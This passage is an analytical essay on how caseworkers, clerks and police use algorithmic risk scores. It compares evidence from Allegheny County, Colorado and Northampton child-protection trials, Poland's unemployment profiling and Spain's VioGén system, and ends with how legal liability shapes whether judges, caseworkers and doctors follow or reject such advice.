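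Two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose. The study's methods are careful and its data cover a decade, but its explanation of the result deserves some caution. It attributes much of the effect to the default and says that the software fault affected only a small fraction of calls. But according to the 2022 counts, most flags were missing until at least the end of 2017. The gap among high-scoring calls had already dropped by then, so high displayed scores must have caused part of the drop.

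The default may have mattered more for making the change last. Across all calls, the racial gap fell sharply at first and then partly returned, much as Kentucky's judges drifted back towards money bail. The improvement lasted among calls with the highest scores. In *Better Together?* (2025), a trial elsewhere of a score with no default, the gap narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, seem to tell the opposite story, in which staff rescued the county from a biased tool. They compared staff decisions with an imaginary policy under which the score alone decided, and found that staff had cut the racial gap from 20 points to 9. The county then sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce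 Racial Disparities*, re-ran the figures, which also cover the period before the tool:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Both accounts can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff using the tool (second row) with staff alone (first row) to measure the effect of adding the tool. Cheng and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone (third row) to estimate the effect of removing the staff. The gap was smaller for staff using the tool than for either staff or the tool alone.

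The first two rows differ by much less than Rittenhouse and colleagues' 3.3 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues' re-analysis found a gap of 9 points both before and after. These studies cover much shorter periods and count cases differently, so they could have missed a modest effect. So the evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is weaker than the evidence that it did not widen it.

The evidence that staff had a smaller gap than the tool alone is firmer. One objection is that under the imaginary policy, every call with a score of 15 or more is investigated, which would mean investigating more children than staff did. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore held the total number of investigations constant. The tool alone would then have had a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 for the staff who used it.

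But a smaller gap does not prove that the overrides were wise. The 17.9-point gap would also have fallen to about 9 if staff had followed the tool on half the calls and decided the rest by coin toss. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff responded to the score the same way for Black children as for others. The gap was smaller because staff also relied on other facts, not because they made a special effort to override high scores for Black families.

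Interviews suggest what some of those facts were. In a blog post about the study, the university research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant to the family's current situation. Such judgments would tend to help Black families if old records raise their scores more often.

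The original analysis found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. They also argue that the comparison is unfair, because it judges staff by the outcomes the tool predicts over the next two years, while staff are trying to decide something else.

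### Why staff could correct the scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues think three conditions helped. Staff could open the underlying records, they had time to read them, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A Kentucky judge on the telephone could not open the underlying records and had little time.

The order of the work probably helped as well. Screeners gather information and rate the risk and the child's immediate safety before they run the tool, so they have their own opinion to compare with the score. Researchers could also use these ratings to tell when screeners deferred to the score and when they already agreed with it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues did not attempt in either of their analyses.

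None of these explanations has been tested directly, because staff all worked under much the same conditions. The best evidence is about experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Newer staff may defer more to the score, in which case corrections will become rarer as senior staff retire. Senior staff may also be keeping to old habits, since they investigated far more often than newer staff even when the score and other facts were the same.

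The tool displays a score without the facts behind it, which may have helped or hurt. If staff had seen "previous investigations: 0" for a family they knew well, someone might have reported the fault within weeks. Instead, they compensated for it call by call. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a neat summary might also have persuaded staff not to open the full records, and they would then have missed the information the software had dropped.

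### The tool today

Allegheny County says its hotline still uses the tool, and it has updated the model several times since the fault. Families have little chance to catch an error. According to an Associated Press investigation that the Pulitzer Center published, neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the score.

In January 2023, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities. The AP reported no finding against the county. The first version of the tool counted the use of public mental health services, which makes the concern understandable. Most research on the tool's fairness compares Black and white children, so it doesn't test for disability discrimination.

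## Other child protection agencies: scores shown without a default

Some agencies show staff a score like Allegheny County's but leave the decision to them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) lists Los Angeles County in California and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas among the users of such tools. Researchers have studied four agencies that showed the score without a default. In one, children seem to have benefited even though staff did not follow the score.

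### Fewer injuries in a Colorado county

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Their paper, *Better Together?*, covers 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers, including a supervisor, reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and agreed which families to investigate. They chose about 30%.

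Teams could open a score for a random set of households. Like Allegheny County's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home. Managers encouraged teams to consult it but did not require them to. Teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. A child who was reported again stayed in the same group, so the trial compares having the score throughout with never having it.

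Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six fell, although visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect. The trial was also too small to show whether removals from home changed.

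This result is surprising given the teams' decisions. With the score, teams investigated the same share of families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Without it, they had investigated children at about the same rate whatever their risk, as the tool measured it, and showing teams the score hardly changed that. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high scorers. Grimon and Mills traced that finding to 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never opened the tool, and have since excluded those children.

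But teams with the score did choose different families to investigate. Among children whose reports the teams closed, those in the group with the score later did 0.06 standard deviations better on the hospital index. The county had not investigated any of these families, and random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start, so teams with the score probably left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them by teams with the score, compared with 6% for teams without it.

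Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a university research group in New Zealand, built the tool and also supplied the trial's scores and random assignments. The trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the two also built Allegheny County's tool. The trial was registered in advance, and the developers did not have the hospital records. Both facts offer some protection against a biased result.

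### Better decisions at the same adherence rate

An invented example shows how a score can improve decisions even when they do not follow it. A team receives 100 reports, each about one child, and has time to investigate 30. Twenty of the children are in danger, and 12 of them are among the 50 children with high scores.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated (of 50) | 15 | 15 |
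| Endangered children among them | 5 | 8 |
| Low-scoring children investigated (of 50) | 15 | 15 |
| Endangered children among them | 3 | 4 |
| Endangered children reached (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Adherence rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong scores overridden minus share of correct scores overridden | 0.32 | 0.48 |

If a high score means "investigate", then a high score is wrong for a safe child and a low score is wrong for a child in danger. By this measure, 46 scores are wrong and 54 are correct. When the score is hidden, the team disagrees with 31 of the wrong scores and 19 of the correct ones. When it is shown, the team disagrees with 35 and 15. The adherence rate stays at 50%, but the team reaches four more children in danger.

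Grimon and Mills think something similar happened in Colorado because the score saved the teams effort. The tool drew on old records, nearly all of which staff could look up themselves, and not on the new allegation. The score condensed a family's history into one number, so a team could concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". These shifts are small, and the economists chose the groups of words themselves, so the notes are only suggestive evidence.

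The pattern of benefits fits this explanation somewhat better. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from harder cases, in which the notes recorded some doubt, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. When staff looked for a score while the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children did no better than those in the control group. This counts against another possible explanation, that the score simply reminded staff to think about the family's past.

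A high score is also not always a good reason for another visit. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so investigating them again might have achieved little. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, they treated the two groups about the same. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The paper also estimates that the score at least halved gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the corrected estimates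 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier versions called this result highly significant because of a software error.

### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Douglas County, also in Colorado, had adopted an earlier tool from the same centre. When the developers scored the county's old cases, they found that staff had closed many reports about the highest-scoring children and investigated many about the lowest-scoring ones (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020). This is weaker evidence for using a score than it seemed, because Grimon and Mills found the same weak link between scores and investigations in their county, where staff had sensible reasons for it.

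Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the Douglas County tool in a randomised trial. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills write that, for these reasons, the trial could not detect effects on children. It did find slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates.

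The county also filmed some of the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with the score. None of these researchers, who include all three from the trial, helped develop the tool. They report that, in the trial as a whole, staff who saw the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

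Agency procedure required teams with the score to open it after their initial discussion and take it into account, and they did. If the score matched their view, they noted the match and moved on, but they found a score in the middle of the scale useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score had ended up in foster care, which would have given the 12 a meaning, but nobody discussed those percentages.

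If the score contradicted the workers, they usually explained it away. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or missed the family's present situation. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. Some of this reasoning was sound, since the tool did not take the new report into account, but some rested on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them.

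Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's injuries more seriously. In the other, the team had set aside a report alleging sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining it with the new report.

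Some staff also saw a downside to departing from the score, even without a default. One team had decided to close a report and worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score". The researchers found no general pattern of this kind.

The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), and took this to confirm that the scores seldom made staff reconsider. This is good evidence that staff did not defer to the scores, but weaker evidence that they gained nothing from them, because Grimon and Mills found an equally flat relationship in a county where the score appears to have protected children. The transcripts are more persuasive, since they record teams defending decisions they had already made. However, the teams knew about the cameras, and the tool was new to them.

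### A score for the morning sessions

Because of a technical limitation, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score in their morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the tool, which the county introduced in December 2021. Vaithianathan belongs to the centre that built the Colorado tools. Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to decide on up to four reports. They could close a report, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation.

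The paper reports that access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the rest to the informal track. It reports no such effect for high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, as they had among Kentucky's judges. The dataset has about 130,000 records, each for one child in one report.

These findings are much less secure than the size of the dataset suggests, because the main regressions use only 6,845 records. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limits that this was impossible, because the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show how morning and afternoon sessions differed before the tool arrived. After it arrived, morning teams took up 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same, and nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

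Whether teams took up more or fewer cases when they used the tool depends on which records the researchers count. Across 12,243 records from after the launch, teams took up 46% of cases when they used the tool and 39% when they did not. In the smaller set used for the main regressions, teams that used the tool took up a share about 6 percentage points lower. With all the statistical controls, the difference is about 9 points for low- and medium-risk cases and much smaller for the others.

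The results for children conflict as well. In one comparison, new reports within two years were about 3 percentage points less common when staff had used the tool, but in another they were 5 percentage points more common. Removals from home within 75 days were more common with the tool, at 0.36% against 0.13%, but those percentages represent only about 16 and 10 children. Staff chose when to use the tool, so these differences may simply reflect which cases they wanted help with.

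Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether teams treated the colours on the screen as recommendations, as Albright's work on bail would suggest. The county had not attached an action to any colour, but teams opened more formal investigations when a slightly higher risk turned the display from orange to red. Most other colour changes made no difference, and teams took up fewer cases when the display moved from "very low" to "low", which is hard to explain. The effect of red is plausible, but it could be chance.

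Staff appear to have used the tool more over time, even as its measured effects shrank. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed its lessons or stopped paying attention to it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. An agency that monitored only whether staff opened the score would see rising use as success.

### Supervisors who moved with the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, either received a risk score with the usual records or worked from the records alone. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them entered foster care. Little changed for children at lower predicted risk.

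Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and the economists found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. The fall in reports is encouraging, but part of it could be a direct result of placing children in foster care. These children no longer live with the parents whose behaviour led to the first report, so teachers and neighbours may have less to notice. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial would be a better test of whether the children were safer.

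### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably arises because staff saw the score at different stages. A screening team decides whether to send anyone, and the new allegation is often enough to decide that. Northampton's trial concerns investigations, where staff can also choose services or foster care. A family's history may matter more for those choices than for deciding whether a call justifies a visit.

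Group decisions can also dilute the effect of a score. In both Colorado counties, a team had to reach agreement, so a worker alarmed by a high score had to persuade several colleagues, whereas a supervisor who decides alone can act on it directly. However, Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced unequal outcomes more when larger teams used it. Since both counties used teams, group decision-making cannot explain why they differed from each other.

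The order of the meeting might explain why the results differed. In the county where children's injuries fell, someone read the report aloud, a colleague opened the score and the team then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team discussed the case and reached a view before opening the score. Seeing the score before the discussion can change what people talk about, while seeing it afterwards mostly confirms or contradicts the view they already hold. Allegheny County's screeners also form an opinion first, which probably helped them notice wrong scores. Seeing the score late may therefore protect independent judgment but make it harder for the score to improve that judgment. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the order.

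The scores also differed in how much staff could learn from them. Douglas County's teams had already spent about three minutes on each family's history, and they expected a long record to produce a high score. A score that matched their expectations added nothing, and few of them understood the tool well enough to learn from a score that surprised them. In the other Colorado county, staff knew what information went into the score, according to Grimon and Mills. The score drew on few facts they could not have found themselves, but it may have saved them some of the work of piecing the history together.

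Grimon and Mills found a benefit because they had hospital records and enough children to compare. If they had looked only at how often teams investigated high-scoring children, they would have concluded that the tool did nothing. The Douglas County trial could have missed a benefit of the same size.

These studies support opposite advice about whether to add a default. Haim and Vaithianathan describe an "adherence paradox", in which a tool that staff may ignore has little effect, so the agency must either accept that or enforce the tool with a rule. They suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and require teams to give reasons for overriding it. They also note that the score predicted removals better than staff decisions did. But, as in Allegheny County, that comparison measures staff against an outcome they were not trying to predict.

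Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county they studied had forced teams to investigate high-scoring children. They conclude that teams using their own judgment alongside the score probably did better, both at protecting children and at treating groups equally. They could not test this in a trial because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone. Their estimate is still a good reason for an agency to check what happens to children before it treats low adherence to the score as a fault.

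## Poland and Spain: officials who rarely changed the computed result

Unlike child protection teams in Colorado, who often went against the score, Polish job-centre clerks and Spanish police officers hardly ever changed the computed result. Early figures from Poland show that clerks left it unchanged in more than 99% of cases, and Spanish officials say police did so in about 95%. But in both countries staff supplied most of the answers that produced the result, and Spain's rules let officers change it in one direction only, so these rates do not by themselves show that the computer was deciding.

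### Three profiles for the unemployed

A 2014 amendment to Poland's employment law required local job centres to give every unemployed person one of three "profiles of assistance". According to the provision quoted in the Constitutional Tribunal's (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) judgment on the scheme, job centres had to set the profile promptly after registration, and the profile defined the range of help suited to the person's needs. The statute left the method to the labour minister. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that no legal act explained how the calculation worked. The ministry refused to disclose the method until an administrative court ruled against the ministry in 2016.

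The tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from the job centre's records. A clerk asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked answers from a fixed list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software combined the points into two totals, called "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and assigned a profile. The shares below come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a German internet research institute.

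| Profile | "Employment potential" | Access to help | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | A limited range, including subsidies for starting a business | 2% |
| II | Average | The widest range of services | 65% |
| III | Lowest | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that were rarely available | 33% |

Most people in profile III therefore got no help, and they had no right of appeal.

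The ministry adjusted the formula on pilot data until the shares of people in profiles I, II and III were close to the 20%, 60% and 20% it wanted. It never estimated how likely people with particular answers were to find work, so the result was not really a prediction. A clerk might think a profile unfair or unhelpful, but had no outcome to check it against.

### Why clerks left the profile alone

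The computed profile was a default. To change it, a clerk had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Ministry figures from 2015, cited by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, show that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles. Their later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), puts the share below 4%. The later figure may cover more years or count changes differently.

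Clerks knew they could change a profile, because 49.3% of them had done so at least once. In 2014 the average clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people. At a rate of 0.58%, a clerk who profiled that many people would make between one and two changes on average. So the clerks who did change profiles seem to have made about three changes each on average.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace this reluctance partly to the written justification, which clerks had to provide only if they changed the profile. Writing it took time, and the ministry could check it. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to write would have made a 5.2-minute interview more than a third longer.

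The ministry's handbook also described clerks' power to change a profile in rather narrow terms, advising that they could use it when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. This fitted the ministry's worry that people would lie to get services, but it offered little encouragement to a clerk who thought the questionnaire itself had misjudged someone.

Although clerks rarely changed the tool's results, 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Some may have meant that they learned nothing new from it, and they could still have agreed with most of its results. Others may have disagreed but thought a correction was not worth the trouble.

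Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers studying over-reliance have focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which staff work. She groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If she is right, warning clerks about automation bias would have done little alone, because they would still have had five minutes per person and would still have had to fill in a form whenever they disagreed.

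### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The 0.58% figure includes only the profiles that clerks changed after the software had produced them. Clerks could also influence the result earlier through the answers they ticked, which they did not have to justify.

Clerks often had to interpret a person's situation to fit the questionnaire. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one clerk ticked "too much competition" if the main obstacle was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe clerks who made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the automatic scoring.

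Other answers were conditional. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the clerk had to decide whether that counted as readiness to commute. The unemployed person could not correct the clerk's choice, because the ministry advised clerks to hide the list of answers. Some people did not know that the clerk was using the interview to profile them.

The HIIG article describes some clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. If clerks made those adjustments through the answers they entered, the official figures would count these cases as full adherence and overstate how far the computer decided.

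Clerks could use this hidden discretion to get an unemployed person into a training programme or to shut a homeless person out of nearly all help. A formal override left a written reason that someone could review. But the ministry made formal overrides troublesome, which gave clerks a reason to use hidden discretion instead.

### The ruling that ended profiling

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against the scheme and persuaded the country's Human Rights Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the judges ruled unanimously that the provisions behind it were unconstitutional, mainly because a ministerial regulation listed the personal data that job centres collected for profiling, when the constitution required a statute to do so.

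Parliament could have met this objection by moving the list into the statute, but the government abandoned profiling in 2019. The ruling did not depend on how often clerks changed a profile, so it gives little guidance on whether decisions are still human when clerks change about 1 in 170. That question matters under EU rules on automated decisions.

### How Spanish police assess partner violence

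Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Interior Ministry launched it in July 2007. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). This instruction, which contains the current protocol, is an agency rule from the ministry's security department, although it belongs to a policy that began with a 2004 statute on gender violence. It took effect on 30 June 2025, together with new software called VioGén-2. An agreement in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026) adds the region of Extremadura to the system.

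Officers must complete a standard risk form in every case, even if the woman has not made a formal complaint, and must do so before she leaves the police station. They mark each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know" after trying to check her account against other sources such as witnesses, relatives and documents. The woman is not allowed to fill in the form herself.

The software then assigns one of four levels using a fixed formula that does not learn from new cases. A psychologist who has long worked on VioGén called it a "simple algorithm" in a statement quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. He said it gives more weight to the items most closely related to repeat offending, but declined to disclose the formula.

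Each level brings measures that police must apply immediately:

| Level | Examples of police measures | Later reassessments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Contact in person or by telephone, and asking the man to hand over his guns if he has a licence | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at the woman's home and workplace, and an escort to court if there may be a risk | Within 30 days |
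| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, and intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Until 2025 there was a fifth level at the bottom, "no appreciable risk". The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad dropped it partly because some women at that level later suffered attacks, some of them serious.

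### A level that officers can only raise

The protocol says that officers make the final decision and may disagree with the software. But its detailed rules only allow them to raise the risk level, and only if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture and believe the woman needs more protection. The same rule applies at each reassessment. An officer who thinks the level is too high must still apply the measures, at least until a later assessment produces a lower level.

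This is reasonable, because a woman can be killed if her risk level is set too low, while a level set too high mostly wastes police time. But an officer guarding someone who is not in danger is unavailable to protect others who need it.

The rule also means that every permitted override creates more work than accepting the computed level. Raising a case from medium to high commits the police to weekly reassessments and frequent checks on the man. If officers can't provide these measures, they must tell their superiors and record the problem in the system. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff needed approval to do less than the score called for but not to do more.

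### What an acceptance rate of 95% can mean

Officials told the New York Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, reprinted in The Star, 2024). AlgorithmWatch attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Both reports predate the current protocol, so the rate may be different now.

Eticas argues in its online summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that the 95% rate leaves decisions about protection to an algorithm, but this does not follow from the rate. Eticas (2024) had offered the ministry a free internal audit, which never took place, so it examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity that works with survivors of domestic violence. The audit did raise a serious concern about transparency, because only 35% of women knew their risk score.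 The 2025 protocol requires officers to tell a woman her level and the most important indicators behind it, so she has a chance to point out mistakes.

Suppose the software assesses 100 women and sets the wrong risk level for 10 of them, five too low and five too high. A perfect officer notices all 10 errors but may correct only the five that are too low, because the rule doesn't allow lowering a level. That officer accepts 95 of the 100 levels, which matches the reported rate. The officer has overridden half of the wrong levels and none of the correct ones, a difference of 0.5, which is the highest the rule allows in this example. A second officer wants to lower the level for 20 women and raise it for none. This officer has to accept all 100 levels, so the record shows perfect adherence even though the officer disagreed with a fifth of them.

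The 95% could therefore have four explanations: officers may defer to the software, agree with it, lack the time to question it, or want to lower the level but be unable to. The most useful evidence would be a record of the level each officer would choose after completing the form but before seeing the result. If that level usually matched the software's, agreement would explain most of the 95%. If officers often chose a higher level and then accepted the software's lower one, that would point to deference or lack of time. If they often chose a lower level, the 95% would include many cases where they disagreed but the one-way rule kept them from lowering the result.

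Workload data could help to separate deference from lack of time. If the same officers raise more levels on quiet shifts than on busy ones, and the cases are similar, lack of time is probably part of the explanation. Changes to the formula offer another test, because some women's answers will produce a different level after the ministry revises it. If the officers' final levels move by the same amount, most officers are probably following the software, since they can't have independently agreed with both versions.

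Investigators would also need to know whether officers change their answers after seeing the level. The protocol lets officers complete the form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours so that they can replace "don't know" answers with facts, and only the last version goes into the police file. But an officer who disagreed with a level could also revise an answer to change it, as some Polish clerks may have done, and might even lower it this way despite the ban on lowering levels. There is no evidence of how often this happens in Spain, but a log of every version would show it. In Poland, investigators could have used a similar log and also checked whether unusually many people scored just inside the boundary of a more generous profile.

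### Killings after a low score

By the time of the New York Times investigation, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, the newspaper found that the system had rated 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. This sounds like strong evidence that the score fails and that officers don't correct it.

Whether the score fails depends on what share of women get low scores. Suppose 85% of all women assessed are at the two lowest levels. If 56% of killings occur there, a woman at a higher level is more than four times as likely to be killed as a woman at a lower one, and the score separates the groups fairly well. If only half of all women are at the two lowest levels, the score predicts killings worse than chance. If police protect high-risk women effectively, the share of killings that follow low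 scores will also rise, because some killings at the higher levels will have been prevented.

Killings are also rare, at about three for every 10,000 women assessed, so a low level can be a reasonable estimate even for a woman who is later killed. The main level estimates the risk of any new attack, not specifically a killing. The current protocol therefore has a separate alert for cases that could become lethal, and the software sends this alert to the judge and prosecutor with the police report.

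Officers could have raised the risk level in any of the 55 cases in which a woman was killed, so if the reported scores were the final ones, no officer raised those women above low. This is evidence of poor oversight only if the officer knew, or could easily have found out, something alarming that the form had missed. A reviewer who already knows that a woman was killed will find warning signs in almost any file, including signs that also appear in thousands of files of women who were never attacked again.

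Repeat violence offers more evidence because it is far more common. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. Researchers could check whether, among women with the same computed level, officers had raised the level more often for those who were later attacked. This test would still understate officers' skill, because raising the level brings protection that may prevent an attack.

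A blind review would avoid that problem. Experienced officers would read the files of women who were killed after a low score, mixed with files of similar women who were not killed, and say which levels they would have raised. The files would have to stop at the date of the original assessment. If the reviewers raised the level much more often for the women who were killed, the original officers probably missed warnings they could have acted on. If the reviewers raised the level equally often for both groups, the files probably contained little to help an officer tell the groups apart.

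## Who pays for departing from a score, and who pays for following it

A Polish clerk who changed a profile had to fill in a form, and a Spanish officer who raises a risk level takes on extra work. For judges, child protection staff and doctors, the more serious consequences come later, if the decision turns out badly. A court may hold a person legally liable and order them to pay damages, and voters, managers or newspapers may blame them whatever the law says. Judges face almost no liability but much blame, while doctors face both.

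### Judges and child protection staff

American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, however mistaken, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing. So a judge who ignores a risk score, or follows it blindly, may have the ruling appealed but won't owe damages for it.

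The pressure on judges therefore comes from elections and headlines, which in Albright's model account for much of the harm a judge suffers from a visible mistake. Following a recommendation only partly protects a judge from them. In 2016 a California judge, Aaron Persky, sentenced a student convicted of sexual assault to six months in jail, broadly in line with the probation department's recommendation. The state's judicial conduct commission found no misconduct, but voters removed him from office in 2018. A probation officer made that recommendation, and voters might react differently to a computed one.

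Child protection workers have narrower immunity. In federal civil rights suits, they usually owe damages only if they violated a right that courts had already clearly established, and many courts give them full immunity for presenting a case to a judge. State laws add other protections. Suits over a failure to act are especially hard to win. In one Wisconsin case, social workers had been recording signs of abuse before a father beat his four-year-old son so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the boy had no constitutional claim against the county, because the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence.

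Under federal law, then, a worker has more to fear from wrongly removing a child than from wrongly closing a call, but wrongly closing a call brings more blame. After eight-year-old Gabriel Fernandez died in Los Angeles County in 2013, the county fired four child protection employees and prosecutors charged them with crimes. The prosecution lasted until 2020, when an appeal court ended it. Fear of blame may be one reason Allegheny County's screeners corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high.

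### Following or rejecting advice in medicine

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell short of the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Each side usually brings expert witnesses to say what the standard required, and in the United States a jury chooses between them.

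Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how this standard would apply to a doctor who gets treatment advice from an AI system. Suppose a cancer patient could receive a standard dose or an unusual one, and only one would help. The advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it.

| Doctor's response | Advice | If the AI advised the standard dose | If the AI advised the unusual dose |
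|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | No injury, no claim | No injury, no claim |
| Follows | Wrong | Injury, but probably no liability | Injury and probable liability |
| Rejects | Right | Injury and probable liability | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Rejects | Wrong | No injury, no claim | No injury, no claim |

The doctor gave the unusual dose in both cells with probable liability, and the AI's advice makes no difference. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore give the standard treatment every time and use the AI only for reassurance. Gerke, who co-wrote the article, told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI to confirm a doctor's own judgment is the safest course for now. But a doctor who uses AI this way would get little from a system whose main value is spotting patients who need unusual treatment.

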